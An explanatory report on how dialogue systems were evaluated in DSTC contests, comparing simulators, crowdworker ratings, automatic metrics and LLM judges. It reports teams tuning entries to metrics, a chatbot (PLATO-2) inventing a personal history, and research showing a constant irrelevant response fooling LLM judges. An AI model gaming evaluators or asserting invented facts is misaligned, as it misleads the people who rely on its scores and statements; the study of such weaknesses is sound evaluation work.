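| | Simulator, facts checked | People, facts checked | People, verdict alone | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 93.0% | 70.2% | 79.4% | 1= |
| Team 2 | 91.4% | 68.8% | 80.8% | 1= |
| Team 3 | 90.8% | 60.0% | 75.6% | 5 |
| Team 4 | 89.8% | 51.4% | 69.2% | 6 |
| Team 6 | 67.7% | 60.8% | 80.4% | 4 |
| Team 7 | 57.8% | 62.0% | 82.6% | 3 |
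| Baseline | 85.0% | 56.8% | 82.4% | – |

The gap between simulated and human results persisted in DSTC9. With facts checked in both tests, the joint winners each scored about 23 points lower with people than with the simulator, the same drop as the DSTC8 leader's. Teams 3 and 4 beat the baseline with the simulator but finished below it on the average that decided the ranking. Team 7 did better with people than with the simulator. The organisers attributed the rise of teams 6 and 7 partly to their weak handling of database facts, but admitted that the size of the discrepancy was unclear. Weak handling of facts explains little of the rise, because both teams would still have come third and fourth if only checked successes had counted.

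The check also exposed a weakness in human scoring, which is that users can tell whether a system answered them but often can't tell whether the answer was true. The baseline did slightly better than both winners on the workers' verdicts alone, but almost a third of its apparent successes failed the database check, compared with about an eighth of Team 1's. Some workers may have copied a fact incorrectly, but that would have affected every system.

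In *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), one of the joint winning teams, described how they had built for the human evaluation. In their own trials with people, users sometimes asked further questions to confirm a booking when the reply left out some details, and this could disrupt the dialogue. The team added rules that rewrote replies before the user saw them, so that the reply to a train booking, for instance, also gave the stations and the departure time. The team reports that this improved the human results a lot. The rules were clearly engineered for the score, but real travellers would presumably want the same details.

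The human ranking may also have influenced what teams built next. In DSTC8, one of the 11 teams had used a GPT-2 system that handled the whole task. A year later, eight of ten teams used a similar single model. The simulator's ranking in DSTC8 would instead have pointed them towards better rules. Similar models had reached the top of the separate MultiWOZ leaderboard by then, so the contest was not the only reason for the change.

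### Language models as users

Language models have since largely replaced hand-written agendas in user simulators. They can phrase a request in many ways, but they are still easier for an agent to serve than real people are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The people and the simulators dealt with the same agent on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

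The simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely showed annoyance. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic users. Four models specially trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than human users did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

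The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed on τ-bench's shopping tasks and replaced the Claude model simulating the user with a newer one. The agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also tested the agent with people recruited in four countries. In the United States, it succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a single average simulated user would hide.

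The simulator was sometimes too hard rather than too easy. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Part of this is probably a selection effect, since an agent can fail a feasible task five times in a row, and there were only three tasks at each level.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested six user simulators on 351 real work sessions. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that best matched real users' behaviour. They also planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work, and found that three existing sets of quality checks each caught only five or six of them.

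Some organisers no longer give teams the simulator. TREC iKAT, a contest for conversational search systems, began using simulated users in 2025. *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* (2025) reports that teams in the contest's interactive task reach a hidden language model over the internet. This makes it harder for teams to practise privately and without limit against the official user, though they can still write their own imitation. *RALI@iKAT 2026* (2026) describes 15 conversations for the 2026 contest in several versions, which keep the user's request the same but vary traits such as patience and command of the language. A language model also scores the results, and a manual evaluation will follow.

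## Human ratings throughout the contest: the DSTC9 interactive evaluation track, 2020–2021

Teams in DSTC9's interactive evaluation track received ratings from people as they built their systems, while the travel-booking teams practised against a simulator. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California ran the track, which had a static task with 33 entries and an interactive task with nine. Teams got their data on 15 June 2020 and had to submit by 5 October, according to ACL's *The Ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9)*. Baidu's chatbot PLATO-2 finished first in both tasks, but its leads were too small to show that it was better than its closest rivals.

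### Why the organisers paid for early ratings

Two of the organisers, Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi, had already described the problem they hoped to solve. Their paper *USR* (2020) says that researchers usually pay for human ratings only at the end of a project, because of the cost, and until then tune their systems to automatic metrics that agree poorly with human judgements. It gives the example of ConvAI2, where human raters preferred another system to the one that led on every automatic metric.

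Mehri and Eskenazi also repeated the ConvAI2 organisers' trick of answering every message with the same meaningless string. On Topical-Chat, the conversation dataset that the static task would use, the string scored 3.6 F1 points higher than a published neural model.

In the static task, a system received part of a Topical-Chat conversation between two people, along with several relevant facts, and wrote the next reply. Gunasekara, Kim and colleagues describe the scoring in *Overview of the Ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge*. During the contest, the organisers computed three automatic metrics on Topical-Chat's validation set for a leaderboard. They also had three crowdworkers rate each of 30 randomly chosen replies. For the final ranking, three crowdworkers rated each entry's replies to the same 100 test contexts, which took 9,900 ratings.

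The crowdworkers answered eight questions about each reply, such as whether it was interesting, relevant and fluent, and then rated their overall impression from 1 to 5. That overall score decided the ranking. None of the questions covered whether the reply used the supplied facts, although Mehri and Eskenazi had included that question when they tested USR. A team could therefore ignore the facts without directly losing marks from the crowdworkers.

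### Three automatic scores for a reply

**METEOR** compares the system's reply with the one the person gave in the recording. Like F1, it combines precision and recall, but it also matches synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", and words with the same stem.

**BERTScore** goes further in accepting paraphrases. The language model BERT represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. BERTScore uses these lists to match each word in one reply to the most similar word in the other. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tested it on the output of 363 translation and image captioning systems, where good answers vary much less than in open conversation.

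**USR** needs no recorded reply. Mehri and Eskenazi trained a relative of BERT, called RoBERTa, on Topical-Chat conversations and used it in two ways:

1. They hid the words of a reply one at a time and measured how probable the model considered each hidden word. Improbable words suggest an unnatural reply.
2. They trained the model to distinguish real replies from random ones, given the conversation or a supplied fact. The probability that a reply is real then measures how well it fits. A bland remark such as "that's cool" appears among both the real and the random replies, so the model should give it a probability of about 0.5, less than a specific and relevant reply would get.

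A formula with weights learned from human ratings combines the results into one score.

In its designers' own test on Topical-Chat, USR's ranking had matched the human one perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1. But the test compared only five sources of replies. Four were settings of a single weak model, with average ratings of 2.29 to 2.76 out of 5, and the fifth was a person, with 4.80. Mehri and Eskenazi recommended USR for tuning a system but warned against using it to claim that one method beats another.

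### What the metric leaders gave up

No metric's top-scoring entry came first in the human ratings. The entry with the highest METEOR score came 11th, the USR leader 13th and the BERTScore leader 23rd. A team from WeChat and the Chinese Academy of Sciences submitted both the METEOR and BERTScore leaders, as well as a third entry that tied for first place. The table shows these entries with Baidu's two.

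| Entry | METEOR | BERTScore | USR | Human rating | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-2 without the supplied facts | 9.1 | 84.9 | 4.26 | 4.281 | 1= |
| PLATO-2 with the supplied facts | 13.1 | 86.2 | 4.59 | 4.280 | 1= |
| WeChat, system built for the interactive task | 6.8 | 84.4 | 3.86 | 4.280 | 1= |
| WeChat, replies selected with METEOR | 16.0 | 87.3 | 4.51 | 4.21 | 11 |
| WeChat, replies selected with BERTScore | 14.7 | 87.6 | 4.34 | 4.13 | 23 |

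The WeChat team reached the top of the metrics through consensus selection, as Li, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *WeChat AI & ICT's Submission for DSTC9 Interactive Dialogue Evaluation Track*. Their model wrote 60 candidate replies to each context. They scored each candidate with METEOR, using the other 59 as reference replies, and kept the one with the highest average. In an example about basketball, the method chose the only candidate that gave the team, the year, the arena and the reason for playing there. Consensus selection raised the METEOR score from 14.2 to 16.0, and the team used BERTScore in the same way for another entry. MERL had used a similar method to raise its automatic scores at DSTC6.

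Mehri and colleagues report that the entry that tied for first used consensus selection. The team contradicts this in its own paper, writing that the joint winner was its system from the interactive task. That system's METEOR score was less than half that of the team's best system on automatic metrics.

The team built entries for the automatic scores even though human ratings were available. These results don't establish that doing so made the replies worse, because the joint winner used different models and nobody rated the METEOR entry's replies without consensus selection.

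PLATO-2 gives a cleaner comparison because the Baidu team entered it once with the supplied facts and once without. *A Unified Pre-training Framework for Conversational AI* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the facts raised PLATO-2's METEOR score by nearly half but left its human rating almost unchanged.

One of their examples suggests why. Two people are discussing students who tweeted about a shooting in Florida. In the recorded reply, one of them abruptly brings up the supplied fact, that Taylor Swift once topped a Canadian music chart with eight seconds of white noise. Without that fact, PLATO-2 generated a reply agreeing that young people could make a difference and asking whether the other person listened to music on their phone. This reply follows the conversation better but has little in common with the recorded one.

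METEOR had some merit here because the task description called for systems to use the facts, and METEOR scores, which were based on the recordings, gave some credit for that. The human questionnaire gave no credit for using the facts, so switching to human ratings also changed which task the teams had to do well.

Across all 33 entries, the rank correlations with human ratings were 0.23 for METEOR, 0.22 for BERTScore and 0.35 for USR. Gunasekara and colleagues conclude that USR was the best of the three, but the evidence is weak. The 95% intervals for USR (roughly 0.01 to 0.62) and METEOR (roughly −0.12 to 0.53) mostly overlap. The human ranking was also partly due to chance, which would have lowered the correlation of even a perfect metric.

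### How much 30 replies can show

The top ten entries had average ratings between 4.210 and 4.281, a range of 0.071 points. Whether differences this small are meaningful depends on how much ratings vary between replies. If the average of three annotators' scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 across replies, an entry's average over n replies has a standard error of 0.6/√n, which is 0.11 for the 30 replies in the running check and 0.06 for the 100 in the final.

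If people rate two entries on separate samples, the difference between their scores includes the errors of both. Its standard error is about 0.15 for 30 replies and 0.085 for 100, so the entire top ten would fit within one standard error.

Using the same contexts for every entry reduces the error, because none can gain from an easier sample. If two entries' scores on the same context have correlation r, the standard error of their difference is

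0.6 × √(2(1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error of the difference is 0.06 instead of 0.085. The gap between first and tenth place would still be only 1.2 standard errors. For it to reach two standard errors, the track would need about 290 shared contexts, or about 570 separate ones for each entry. *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* proposes choosing the smallest gap that matters and estimating the sample size it requires in advance.

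A team working from the running score had much less information. Gunasekara and colleagues mention shared contexts only for the final round. If each submission got a separate sample of 30, a change that made a system 0.1 points worse would still have raised its score about a quarter of the time. Because of the best-of-k effect, a team that tried five equally good versions and kept the highest-scoring one would have overestimated it by about 0.13 points, nearly twice the gap between first and tenth place.

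Such a team would partly be selecting for an easy sample and generous annotators. With a fresh sample each time, that luck does not carry over to the next rating, so the team mainly risks wasting work and dropping good ideas after an unlucky score. Reusing the contexts of the same 30 replies would make two versions easier to compare, but would also let a team gradually fit its system to them.

Gunasekara and colleagues take the low correlations of the metrics as evidence for the importance of ongoing human evaluation. But a poor metric is a reason to use human ratings only if the human sample is a better guide. Let τ be the standard deviation of the entries' true quality. The expected correlation between a 30-reply running score and the final 100-reply score is then

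τ² / √((τ² + 0.11²)(τ² + 0.06²))

The first 23 entries lie within about 0.15 points of each other, so τ was probably small. The correlation is 0.27 if τ is 0.05, 0.47 if it is 0.08, and 0.75 if it is 0.15. With entries this close, the running human score may have predicted the final order barely better than USR did.

Human ratings still have an important advantage over METEOR, because an organiser can reduce their error by buying more of them. Rating 300 replies instead of 30 would cut the standard error by about two-thirds. Computing METEOR on more conversations would make its average more precise but would not correct its faults.

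### Conversations with strangers from Facebook

For the interactive task, the organisers used DialPort, a website that connects researchers' systems with the public. *Beyond Turing* (2019), by the DialPort team, argues for finding people who want to talk to a system, because they respond very differently from people who are paid to talk to it. The organisers advertised on Facebook to find such people. Huynh, Mehri and colleagues (2022), in *The DialPort tools*, explain that the site matched each visitor with a system at random, without identifying it. Visitors knew they would be talking to an AI. They could like or dislike its replies, comment or suggest a better reply, and the organisers passed this feedback to the developers.

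The organisers also aimed to collect at least 100 conversations for every system submitted during the contest. Three crowdworkers read and rated each conversation. By the same calculation as before, 100 conversations would give a standard error of about 0.06 if their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6, though ratings of whole conversations may well vary more than ratings of single replies.

For the final ranking, the organisers collected conversations with all eleven systems, including two baselines, over the same period so that the audiences would be comparable. After removing offensive conversations, they had 4,651 from the $2,500 advertising budget. They kept the 2,960 that lasted at least four turns, at an advertising cost of about 84 cents each. Crowdworkers then rated 200 conversations for each system, which required 6,600 paid readings that the advertising budget did not cover.

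| System | Average turns | FED | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PLATO-2) | 12.44 | 4.97 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 13.47 | 4.79 | 4.14 |
| 3 (WeChat) | 8.89 | 4.61 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 4.68 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 9.82 | 4.53 | 3.93 |
| 6 (DialoGPT baseline) | 8.75 | 4.72 | 3.87 |
| 7 | 8.51 | 4.41 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 7.67 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| 9 | 6.53 | 4.64 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 7.35 | 4.80 | 3.69 |
| 11 (Transformer baseline) | 5.80 | 3.69 | 3.60 |

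PLATO-2's lead of 0.01 over system 2 is too small to indicate a difference in quality. The crowdworkers rated system 2 slightly more coherent and consistent, and PLATO-2 more informative and better at discussing a topic in depth. The 0.55-point gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

The human scores came from people who read the transcripts, so the volunteers who had the conversations did not decide the ranking. This avoided the problem that had led the ConvAI2 organisers to discard their volunteers' ratings, but it left out the users' own opinions, which had differed widely from outside raters' in the Alexa Prize. *FineD-Eval* (2022) reports moderate agreement among the three annotators who rated the DSTC9 transcripts and suggests that their ratings may favour qualities related to coherence.

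Leaving short conversations, 36% of the total, out of the human ratings also meant that a system could drive away many visitors without lowering its score. Many of the people who left after a turn or two may have clicked on the advertisement by accident, but others may have left because the first reply was poor.

Readers also could not check many of a system's claims. In a conversation that Huynh and colleagues reproduce, PLATO-2 says it has just made coffee, played the clarinet in high school and took up the trumpet in college. The questionnaire covered whether a system was consistent, likeable and informative, but not whether it told the truth, so a chatbot with a coherent but invented life could do well on all three measures.

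### Scoring a conversation by the likely next remark

The organisers' automatic metric for whole conversations was FED ("fine-grained evaluation of dialog"), which estimates what a user would say next. If the likely answer is "That is really interesting!", the system has presumably said something interesting. *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022), which describes a later metric based on FED, gives the opposite example, in which a likely answer of "I don't understand what you are saying" means the system's reply probably made no sense.

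Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) introduced the FED metric in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*. They wrote a set of remarks that a user might make for each of 18 qualities, such as being interesting or understanding the user. FED uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions, to calculate how probable each remark would be, so it needs neither a recorded reply nor any human ratings to learn from.

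FED had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the final human ratings, which was not statistically significant with 11 systems (p = 0.13). Gunasekara and colleagues' table shows that FED ranked system 10 second, just above system 2, while the crowdworkers ranked system 10 tenth. This contradicts the paper's statement that FED correctly identified the top two systems. Without system 10, the correlation would have been about 0.75.

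FED may also favour systems that resemble the model behind it. The WeChat team noticed that the DialoGPT baseline had a higher FED score than their own system, 4.72 against 4.61, although people rated theirs 0.21 points higher. They suspected that the baseline benefited because FED relies on DialoGPT. One comparison isn't enough to establish this bias, but it is a good reason to avoid scoring a model with a metric built from the same model.

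*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) later tested FED on individual conversations from the contest and found a correlation of only 0.13 with human ratings. Like conversation length in the Alexa Prize, FED can help to compare systems but is almost useless for judging a single conversation, so it would have done little to help a developer find the conversations that went wrong.

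### Conversation length as a score

The average number of turns predicted the human ranking much better than FED did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Even with only 11 systems, the 95% interval is roughly 0.79 to 0.99. Gunasekara and colleagues call conversation length an important metric for live evaluation because people are more likely to keep talking to a better system. The 2017 Alexa Prize had produced a similarly strong correlation across its bots.

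Longer conversations received higher ratings, but this may be partly because the raters could see how long each conversation was. They may have taken length as a sign that the user was enjoying the conversation, or given higher marks for variety and depth because there was more to read. Rating excerpts of equal length would show whether the same systems still scored highest.

Average conversation length worked well as a check on the DSTC9 ratings partly because systems were not ranked by it, so teams had little to gain by inflating it. If the organisers had ranked systems by number of turns, teams would have had a reason to pad their conversations, as Alexa Prize teams had done with quizzes.

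### Whether the interactive task was a better test

The interactive scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.15, while many of the static scores were nearly identical. Gunasekara and colleagues infer that interactive evaluation tests systems more thoroughly and better reflects what they can do. This is plausible, but the wider range is weak evidence for it.

The two ranges cover different groups of systems. The interactive range includes two baselines, one of them well below most of the field, while the static range of 0.071 covers only the best ten of 33 entries. Scores can also spread out for reasons unrelated to how good a system is to talk to, as they would if the systems were ranked by typing speed.

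Differences between systems are likely to be larger in whole conversations, however, because each reply is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose one system makes a bad mistake in 5% of its replies and another in 10%, and that mistakes are independent. On single replies, they differ by 5 percentage points. Over nine replies, the first system makes at least one bad mistake in 37% of conversations and the second in 61%. If one such mistake spoils a conversation, the difference is 24 points.

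The data that Mehri and Eskenazi collected to test FED provide better evidence. Crowdworkers rated 124 conversations that people had with Google's chatbot Meena, the chatbot Mitsuku or another person. They rated three replies from each conversation, then the whole conversation.

| | Mitsuku | Meena | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole conversation | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |

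Meena scored higher than the humans on single replies, and Mitsuku scored almost as high as they did. On whole conversations, the humans were clearly best and Mitsuku was far behind. The second ranking is more plausible, which a wider range of scores alone would not show. Because both sets of ratings covered the same conversations, this supports judging whole conversations, but it does not separately show how much is gained by having each system talk to live users.

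People also seem to adapt to single-reply scoring. When Mehri and Eskenazi tested USR on Topical-Chat, they had someone write a new reply to each context. The new replies averaged 4.80, compared with 4.25 for the original human replies. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the new writers had the rating in mind, while the original speakers cared more about the conversation as a whole. A short answer that lets the other person talk may work well in a conversation but look dull by itself.

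### Whether ongoing ratings changed the designs

The winning design predated the contest's feedback. *PLATO-2* (2020) appeared in June 2020, the month teams received their data. The system had 1.6 billion parameters, which was very large for its time, and Baidu had trained it on 684 million pairs of messages and replies from Reddit. It generates several replies to each message, and a second model picks the one that best fits the conversation. Bao and colleagues describe no changes made in response to the running ratings, though they may have used the ratings for smaller adjustments.

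The WeChat team's paper contains better evidence that live conversations influenced a design. Its interactive system took candidate replies from the public version of PLATO-2 and from the team's own model, then chose among them in stages:

1. It removed replies containing abusive words.
2. It kept the ten that fitted the conversation best, according to PLATO-2's scoring model.
3. It removed any that contradicted something said earlier.
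4. From the rest, it picked the reply with the highest score from DialogRPT, a model trained on how Reddit users had reacted to comments.

In the team's interactive experiments, DialogRPT had often picked replies that did not fit the conversation, so the team used PLATO-2's scores to remove those first. The team had also noticed that real users often change the subject, which rarely happened in the training data. It cut some training conversations short and joined others together to add more changes of topic.

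Li and colleagues don't say whether these experiments used DialPort's visitors or the team's own testers. Either way, a fixed set of recorded conversations would have made both problems harder to notice. The team said it aimed to improve flexibility, topic depth and consistency, which are three of the ten qualities on the crowdworkers' form. These are also sensible aims for any chatbot, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the team was designing its system to score well on the form.

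The same team's static entries show that metric tuning continued even though human ratings came early and decided the official ranking. Since a team could submit several entries, it could aim one at METEOR, another at BERTScore and a third at human raters, and lead or share the lead on all three. This is a sensible strategy for a research group that wants to report a first place.

Every team had access to the ongoing ratings, so there was no comparison group and nobody can say how the systems would have turned out without them. The strongest entries also used better pretrained models than were available for earlier contests. Even if the organisers had withheld the ratings from some teams at random, nine interactive entries would have been enough to detect only a very large difference. A single team could have run a smaller test by developing two copies of one system, one guided by human ratings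 and the other by automatic metrics, and comparing them in new conversations.

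## Contests to build the metrics, and language models as judges, 2021–2026

After automatic metrics performed poorly at DSTC9, DSTC hosted three contests over the next four years to find better ones. Teams entered programs that score chatbots, and the organisers ranked each program by how well its scores agreed with human ratings on hidden data. By 2023 the leading entry included a prompted language model, and by 2025 organisers of other contests were using language models for part of the official marking.

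### What a correlation rewards

All three contests used Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n items without ties, and d is the difference between an item's rank in the human ratings and its rank in the program's scores, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a program that scores them 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 gets a perfect correlation of 1, even though it scores the worst reply almost as high as the best.

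A program can also do well just by recognising which chatbot wrote a reply. Suppose people rank all three replies from a strong bot above all three from a weak one. A program that separates the two bots but puts each bot's replies in reverse order scores ρ = 0.54 (Σd² = 16). That is well above the winning average at DSTC10, but a developer who used the program to improve either bot would make it worse. A high correlation is therefore easier to reach when the test data mixes very good and very bad systems.

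Disagreement between raters limits the correlation from above. If two raters' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, the average of k raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and even a program that measured true quality perfectly would be expected to reach only about √R. In one of the DSTC10 development datasets, annotators agreed with each other at 0.42. With eight raters per reply, the ceiling is about 0.92. With one rater, it is 0.65.

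The table shows the average correlations on the hidden data. They are not comparable between rows, because the data and the rated qualities differ.

| Contest | Hidden test data | Baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC10 | 18,641 items from five datasets | 0.184 | 0.296 |
| DSTC11, three languages | 4,839 single replies | 0.184 | 0.488 |
| DSTC11, three languages | 277 whole conversations | 0.505 | 0.685 |
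| DSTC11, English paraphrases | 2,105 single replies | 0.339 | 0.489 |
| DSTC11, English paraphrases | 59 whole conversations | 0.480 | 0.303 |
| DSTC12 | 120 whole conversations | 0.168 | 0.150 |

### DSTC10: the fall from development to test

*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* describes the DSTC10 track, which nine teams entered. They could tune their programs on 14 public datasets of rated dialogue. The organisers did not let them train a model directly on human quality scores, because such a model could easily overfit and then fail on new kinds of conversation. The baseline combined a reply's similarity in meaning to the previous message with a language model's estimate of how well the reply followed from the context.

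The three leading teams all built ensembles, which combine several metrics into one score. Team 5, the winner, used seven metrics in five categories. Team 8 grouped its metrics by what they measured, such as specificity or relevance to the context, and combined them with linear regression.

Every team did worse on the hidden data. The winner fell from 0.389 to 0.296 and Team 8 from 0.394 to 0.282. The organisers expected a drop because the hidden datasets differed from the public ones. But their own baseline rose from 0.137 to 0.184, so the hidden data was not harder for every method. This suggests some of the teams' losses came from tuning to the development sets.

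Team 7 fell much further. Its average of 0.522 on the development data was the best by a wide margin, and it led on 11 of the 14 datasets. On the hidden data it averaged 0.023, the lowest of all. Overfitting could have contributed, but an overfitted metric would normally keep some of its correlation, and Team 7's was close to zero on all five hidden datasets. A technical error, such as submitting scores in the wrong order, would produce this result. The organisers published no description of the team's system, so the cause is unknown.

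The choice of datasets also influenced who won. The final score averaged 11 correlations, one for each quality that people rated in each dataset. Two new datasets had four rated qualities each and the other three had one each, so the new datasets supplied eight of the 11. If each dataset had counted equally, Team 1 would have finished first with an average of about 0.306, ahead of Team 5 with 0.285.

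### DSTC11: three languages and a prompted ChatGPT

Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, describe two tasks. In the first, a single program had to score dialogue in English, Spanish and Chinese. In the second, a program had to score English dialogue that the organisers had paraphrased, and the aim was to match its accuracy on the original wording. People had rated single replies for appropriateness, richness of content, grammar and relevance, and whole conversations for coherence, likeability, informativeness and overall quality.

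Team 4 won three of the four rankings among the teams and came second to the baseline in the other. Its system combined two groups of metrics. The first used trained models to estimate, for example, whether a reply was a plausible next message. For the second, the team prompted ChatGPT to rate the same qualities that people had rated. The team used part of the development data to learn how to weight the metrics. On single replies in three languages, its best entry reached 0.488, against 0.184 for the baseline.

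The result for whole conversations is less reliable. The final score weighted the three languages equally, so the Spanish test counted for a third of it despite containing only three conversations. Team 4 and the baseline both scored 0.808 in Spanish, so Team 4's lead came entirely from English and Chinese, where it averaged 0.624 and the baseline 0.353.

Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues report no development scores to compare with the test results, but they do report that Team 6 chose its settings using 157 test examples that it had rated itself. This gave the team information about the test without access to the official ratings. Its language model gave every reply the same grammar score. Constant scores can't be correlated with the official ratings, so the team submitted random numbers instead. It still came second on paraphrased single replies.

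The organisers also had to prepare the human ratings carefully. To rate the new English conversations, they hired crowdworkers from a pool they already knew, because without that pool the agreement between annotators was close to random.

### DSTC12: ten qualities and small models

In 2025 the organisers limited teams to openly available language models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to encourage efficient methods that did not depend on the strongest commercial models. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* that students chatted with bots for about 15 turns and then filled in a survey. Programs had to predict ten ratings, including empathy, trust, relevance, curiosity and overall quality. Teams had 185 rated conversations for development and could submit to the hidden test five times.

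Both teams finished behind the baseline, which was Llama-3-8B prompted to give all ten ratings. The baseline's average correlation was 0.168, compared with 0.150 for Team 1 and 0.136 for Team 2. With 120 conversations, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so these differences are too small to rank the methods reliably.

The scoring rule also ignored whether a correlation was positive or negative, in case a team had reversed a scale. A program that ranked conversations backwards therefore earned the same score as one that ranked them correctly, and random numbers would score about 0.07 on average. If the signs had counted, the baseline would have averaged 0.122, Team 2 0.090 and Team 1 0.060, reversing the order of the two teams.

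Some of the qualities were hard to tell apart. The baseline's prompt defined skill and talent in almost the same words, but the correlation between the baseline's scores and the human ratings was −0.10 for skill and 0.10 for talent.

Team 1 (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with prompted ones in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. For the prompted models, the team tried five kinds of prompt, three language models and several ways of shortening the conversation, and kept the best combination for each quality. They made these choices on half of the development data, or about 60 conversations for most qualities. The correlations had an average standard deviation of 0.12 across ways of presenting the conversation. A correlation measured on 60 conversations has a standard error of about 0.13 from chance alone, so many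 of the combinations may have scored best by chance.

Their trained models did well on some qualities in development but lost accuracy on the test, which they take as a sign of overfitting. A hybrid that used the better method for each quality also generalised poorly to the test. They cite the data as another possible cause, since each conversation had only one rater and the rating scales changed between development and test. A simple change of scale cannot lower a rank correlation, but inconsistent scales within the development data could have misled the training.

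Mendonça and colleagues think most of the drop between development and test probably has another cause: all the metrics gave relatively high scores to conversations with the chatbot Mistral, but people ranked it much lower. Averaging the metrics in an ensemble would not fix this error, because they all share it.

The low scores at DSTC12 say little about today's best judges, since the size limit excluded the strongest models even in 2025.

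### How a language model judges

An LLM judge receives written instructions, such as "rate empathy from 1 to 5", followed by the conversation. It may also get a reference answer or the facts that a reply should contain. Developers often ask the judge for an explanation before it generates a score or names the better of two replies. An ordinary program then extracts the verdicts and averages the results. *From Documents to Dialogue* (2025) used this method to evaluate an AI assistant and found 85% agreement between the judge and human-annotated preferences.

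According to *ComperDial* (2024), the language model used as a judge in the Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge (CPDC) first assesses each reply separately. It then assesses all the replies together and adds or subtracts points for problems such as superficial answers, which may become obvious only over several turns.

The practical case for LLM judges is strong. *SIGIR 2025* (2025) reports that 70 teams in the 2025 LiveRAG challenge each had two hours to answer 500 questions. At one minute per answer, a person would need more than 580 hours to judge the maximum of 35,000 answers. The organisers had a language model score correctness and faithfulness to the sources, then reviewed the top-ranked entries by hand. In CPDC, by contrast, human evaluation took longer than planned and delayed the results.

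A language model judge could also have rated thousands of replies for each DSTC9 entry, instead of the 30 in the running check. Teams can get a score from such a judge the same day, while they still remember what they changed.

Repeatability is another advantage of language-model judges. An organiser who keeps the same model, prompt and settings can apply one standard to every team and rescore an old system alongside a new one. Repeatability also makes bias easier to study, because a researcher can have the judge score a reply with and without padding and compare the scores, whereas a human judge would remember the first version.

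LLM judges can also be accurate, particularly when they have a correct answer to compare with. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 judgements of whether models' answers were right, and their majority verdicts agreed strongly with the LLM judge's. This result may not carry over to open conversation, where there is usually no single right answer. But the older metrics also performed poorly there, and Team 4's success at DSTC11 suggests that prompted language models can help to improve on them.

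### Biases that more ratings do not remove

The best-known biases concern length, position and style. A judge may give higher marks to longer replies, even when the extra text adds nothing. When it compares two replies, its verdict may depend on which one comes first. Organisers can test for this by running each comparison in both orders and counting only wins that hold in both. A judge may also give higher marks to text from the same model or a similar one. Elizabeth and colleagues call this self-preference bias and list it among the open problems.

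Whether such errors matter depends on how they are distributed. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge agrees with them 85% of the time. If the judge is equally likely to err whichever system people prefer, A still wins, with 57% of the verdicts. If all the mistakes favour B, perhaps because B writes longer replies, B wins with 55%. The agreement rate is 85% in both cases, but in the second, collecting more verdicts would make the wrong result look more certain.

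At ConvAI2, a meaningless fixed reply had beaten every team on word overlap. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that an entrant could exploit LLM judges in a similar way. A program that always gave the same irrelevant response got top scores on three popular language model benchmarks: an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval win rate was this high even after a correction for response length.

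These were deliberate attacks, and the results do not show that any ranked model had cheated. The researchers called for anti-cheating measures and warned that someone could use language models to write less obvious cheating responses. In 2025, the organisers of LiveRAG and CPDC had people look at the leading entries, which would expose a system that always gave the same reply. CPDC also averaged the judge's score with a different kind of metric. Neither precaution would reliably catch a system that gave sensible answers in a style the judge overrated.

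### HumDial: half the marks from a model

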